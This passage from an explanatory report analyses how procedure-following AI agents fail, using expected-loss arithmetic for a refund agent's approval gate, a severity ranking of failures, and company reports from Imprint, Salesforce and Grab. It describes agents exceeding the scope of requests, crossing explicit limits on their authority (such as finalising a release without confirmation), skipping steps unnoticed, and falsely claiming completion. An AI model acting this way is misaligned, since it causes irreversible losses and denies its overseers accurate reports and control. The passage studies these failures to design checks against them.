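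Now suppose the payment tool blocks any refund that lacks a required approval. The agent still makes its 40 mistakes, but the tool blocks each payment. If this check always works and the agent has no other way to pay, the expected loss from this failure falls from $3,000 to zero. The 40 refunds then go to a manager, as the procedure requires.

A real gate may have faults, such as accepting an approval for a different amount. If it let one of the 40 bad payments through and nobody caught it, the shop would lose $300. To match that by detection alone, the shop would have to catch 39 of the 40 in time (97.5%), instead of 30. The shop should also include the cost of any valid refunds the gate blocks.

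The gate does nothing about unlogged cases or refunds on the wrong order, so the shop should repeat the calculation for each kind of failure. Even a rare failure can account for most of the expected loss. For example, an irreversible accident that costs $50,000 and happens on average once in 1,000 runs has an expected loss of $50,000 over 1,000 runs. The shop also has about a 37% chance of completing those runs without such an accident, so a month without one is weak evidence of safety.

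### Which failures matter most

Ranking failures by frequency alone puts them in the wrong order of seriousness. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, breaking a developer's explicit constraint was the most common problem, at 38% of all episodes, while exceeding the scope of the request accounted for 10%. But 90.5% of episodes only wasted the developer's time or reduced their trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversed damage, and just 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalising a software release without confirmation.

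Failures may do more lasting damage in other kinds of work. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but a shop may not be able to recall a payment. Tang and colleagues also counted only problems that a developer noticed and objected to, and a customer who gets a refund without the required approval has no reason to complain. A language model classified how severe the problems were, and it agreed with the experts' labels in only 64% of a sample. When the sessions show how a problem ended, the agent had corrected itself only 3% of the time, so the low rate of lasting damage depends partly on developers who were watching.

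No study has measured all six failures in the same setting, so any ranking involves judgement. This one ranks them for the refund agent, from most to least serious. It gives the most weight to reversibility, because finding an irreversible mistake later doesn't undo it.

| Failure | Can the shop undo it? | Will anyone notice without a check? | How often does it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing approval | Often not, once the money has gone | No, the refund looks normal | Often when the agent must find the approval itself, rarely when it has a clear decision |
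| Out-of-scope action | Sometimes not at all | Often, but too late | Rarely if the agent has few tools |
| Lost rule | Depends on the rule | Rarely | Often after compaction |
| Wrong or invented argument | Partly | If the customer gets too little | Often, especially in batches |
| Wrong branch | Usually, unless it bypasses an approval | Sometimes | More often as decisions accumulate |
| Skipped step | Usually, if it is a late step such as logging | Rarely | Often in long procedures |

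For an agent with a command line and access to live data, out-of-scope actions should rank first, because a single command can cause a larger loss than any one refund. A skipped step would also rank much higher if it were the fraud check. False completion claims aren't in the table because they cause little loss by themselves, but they make every other failure harder to notice.

### Reports from production

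Companies that use these workflows mostly report anecdotes and headline figures, but these fit this ranking fairly well. The clearest case of prose being good enough comes from Imprint. In *Building an internal agent*, Larson says that starting with a prompt "works for many cases". His workflow for marking merged code changes was an exception, because a wrong mark looked the same as a right one. Prose seems to suit tasks where mistakes do little harm and somebody will notice them.

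A skipped step can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody is waiting for its result. *The Control Layers of AI*, a blog post, describes how the home security company Vivint used Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, to send satisfaction surveys after customer service calls. Some surveys didn't go out, and according to the post nobody noticed for weeks. Salesforce found that the agents were skipping steps and added more structure around them. This account is second-hand, and the delay is unconfirmed. Comparing the number of calls and surveys each day would have exposed the problem early.

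Salesforce has since moved towards fixed execution for important processes. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that models become less consistent as workflows get more complex. He said that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services or healthcare. The company's Agent Script leaves conversation to the model but runs the core process with fixed logic. Salesforce has an interest in this argument because it sells Agent Script, but it is also admitting a weakness in agents it had already sold.

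Grab, a delivery and ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, reports the most impressive figures, with over 99.8% accuracy in initial evaluations of agents guided by standard operating procedures. Its agent for investigating stolen accounts cut the time per case from 23 minutes to 3 and automated 87% of cases. These are the company's own results, and they don't show that agents can reliably follow prose alone. According to BestHub's *How Grab Leverages Large‑Model Agents to Transform Risk Analysis*, Grab's staff write the procedures as plain text, but software turns each one into a tree that the agent works through node by node.

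Grab also uses a model for refunds on incomplete food orders. The model judges how much a missing item mattered, so a soup without its broth gets a full refund. Grab says this replaced rigid decision trees and that its support teams now handle about 32,000 fewer tickets a month. That figure measures workload and doesn't show how many refunds were right. The model appears to make one judgement rather than carry out a whole procedure, and a wrong answer usually costs no more than a meal.
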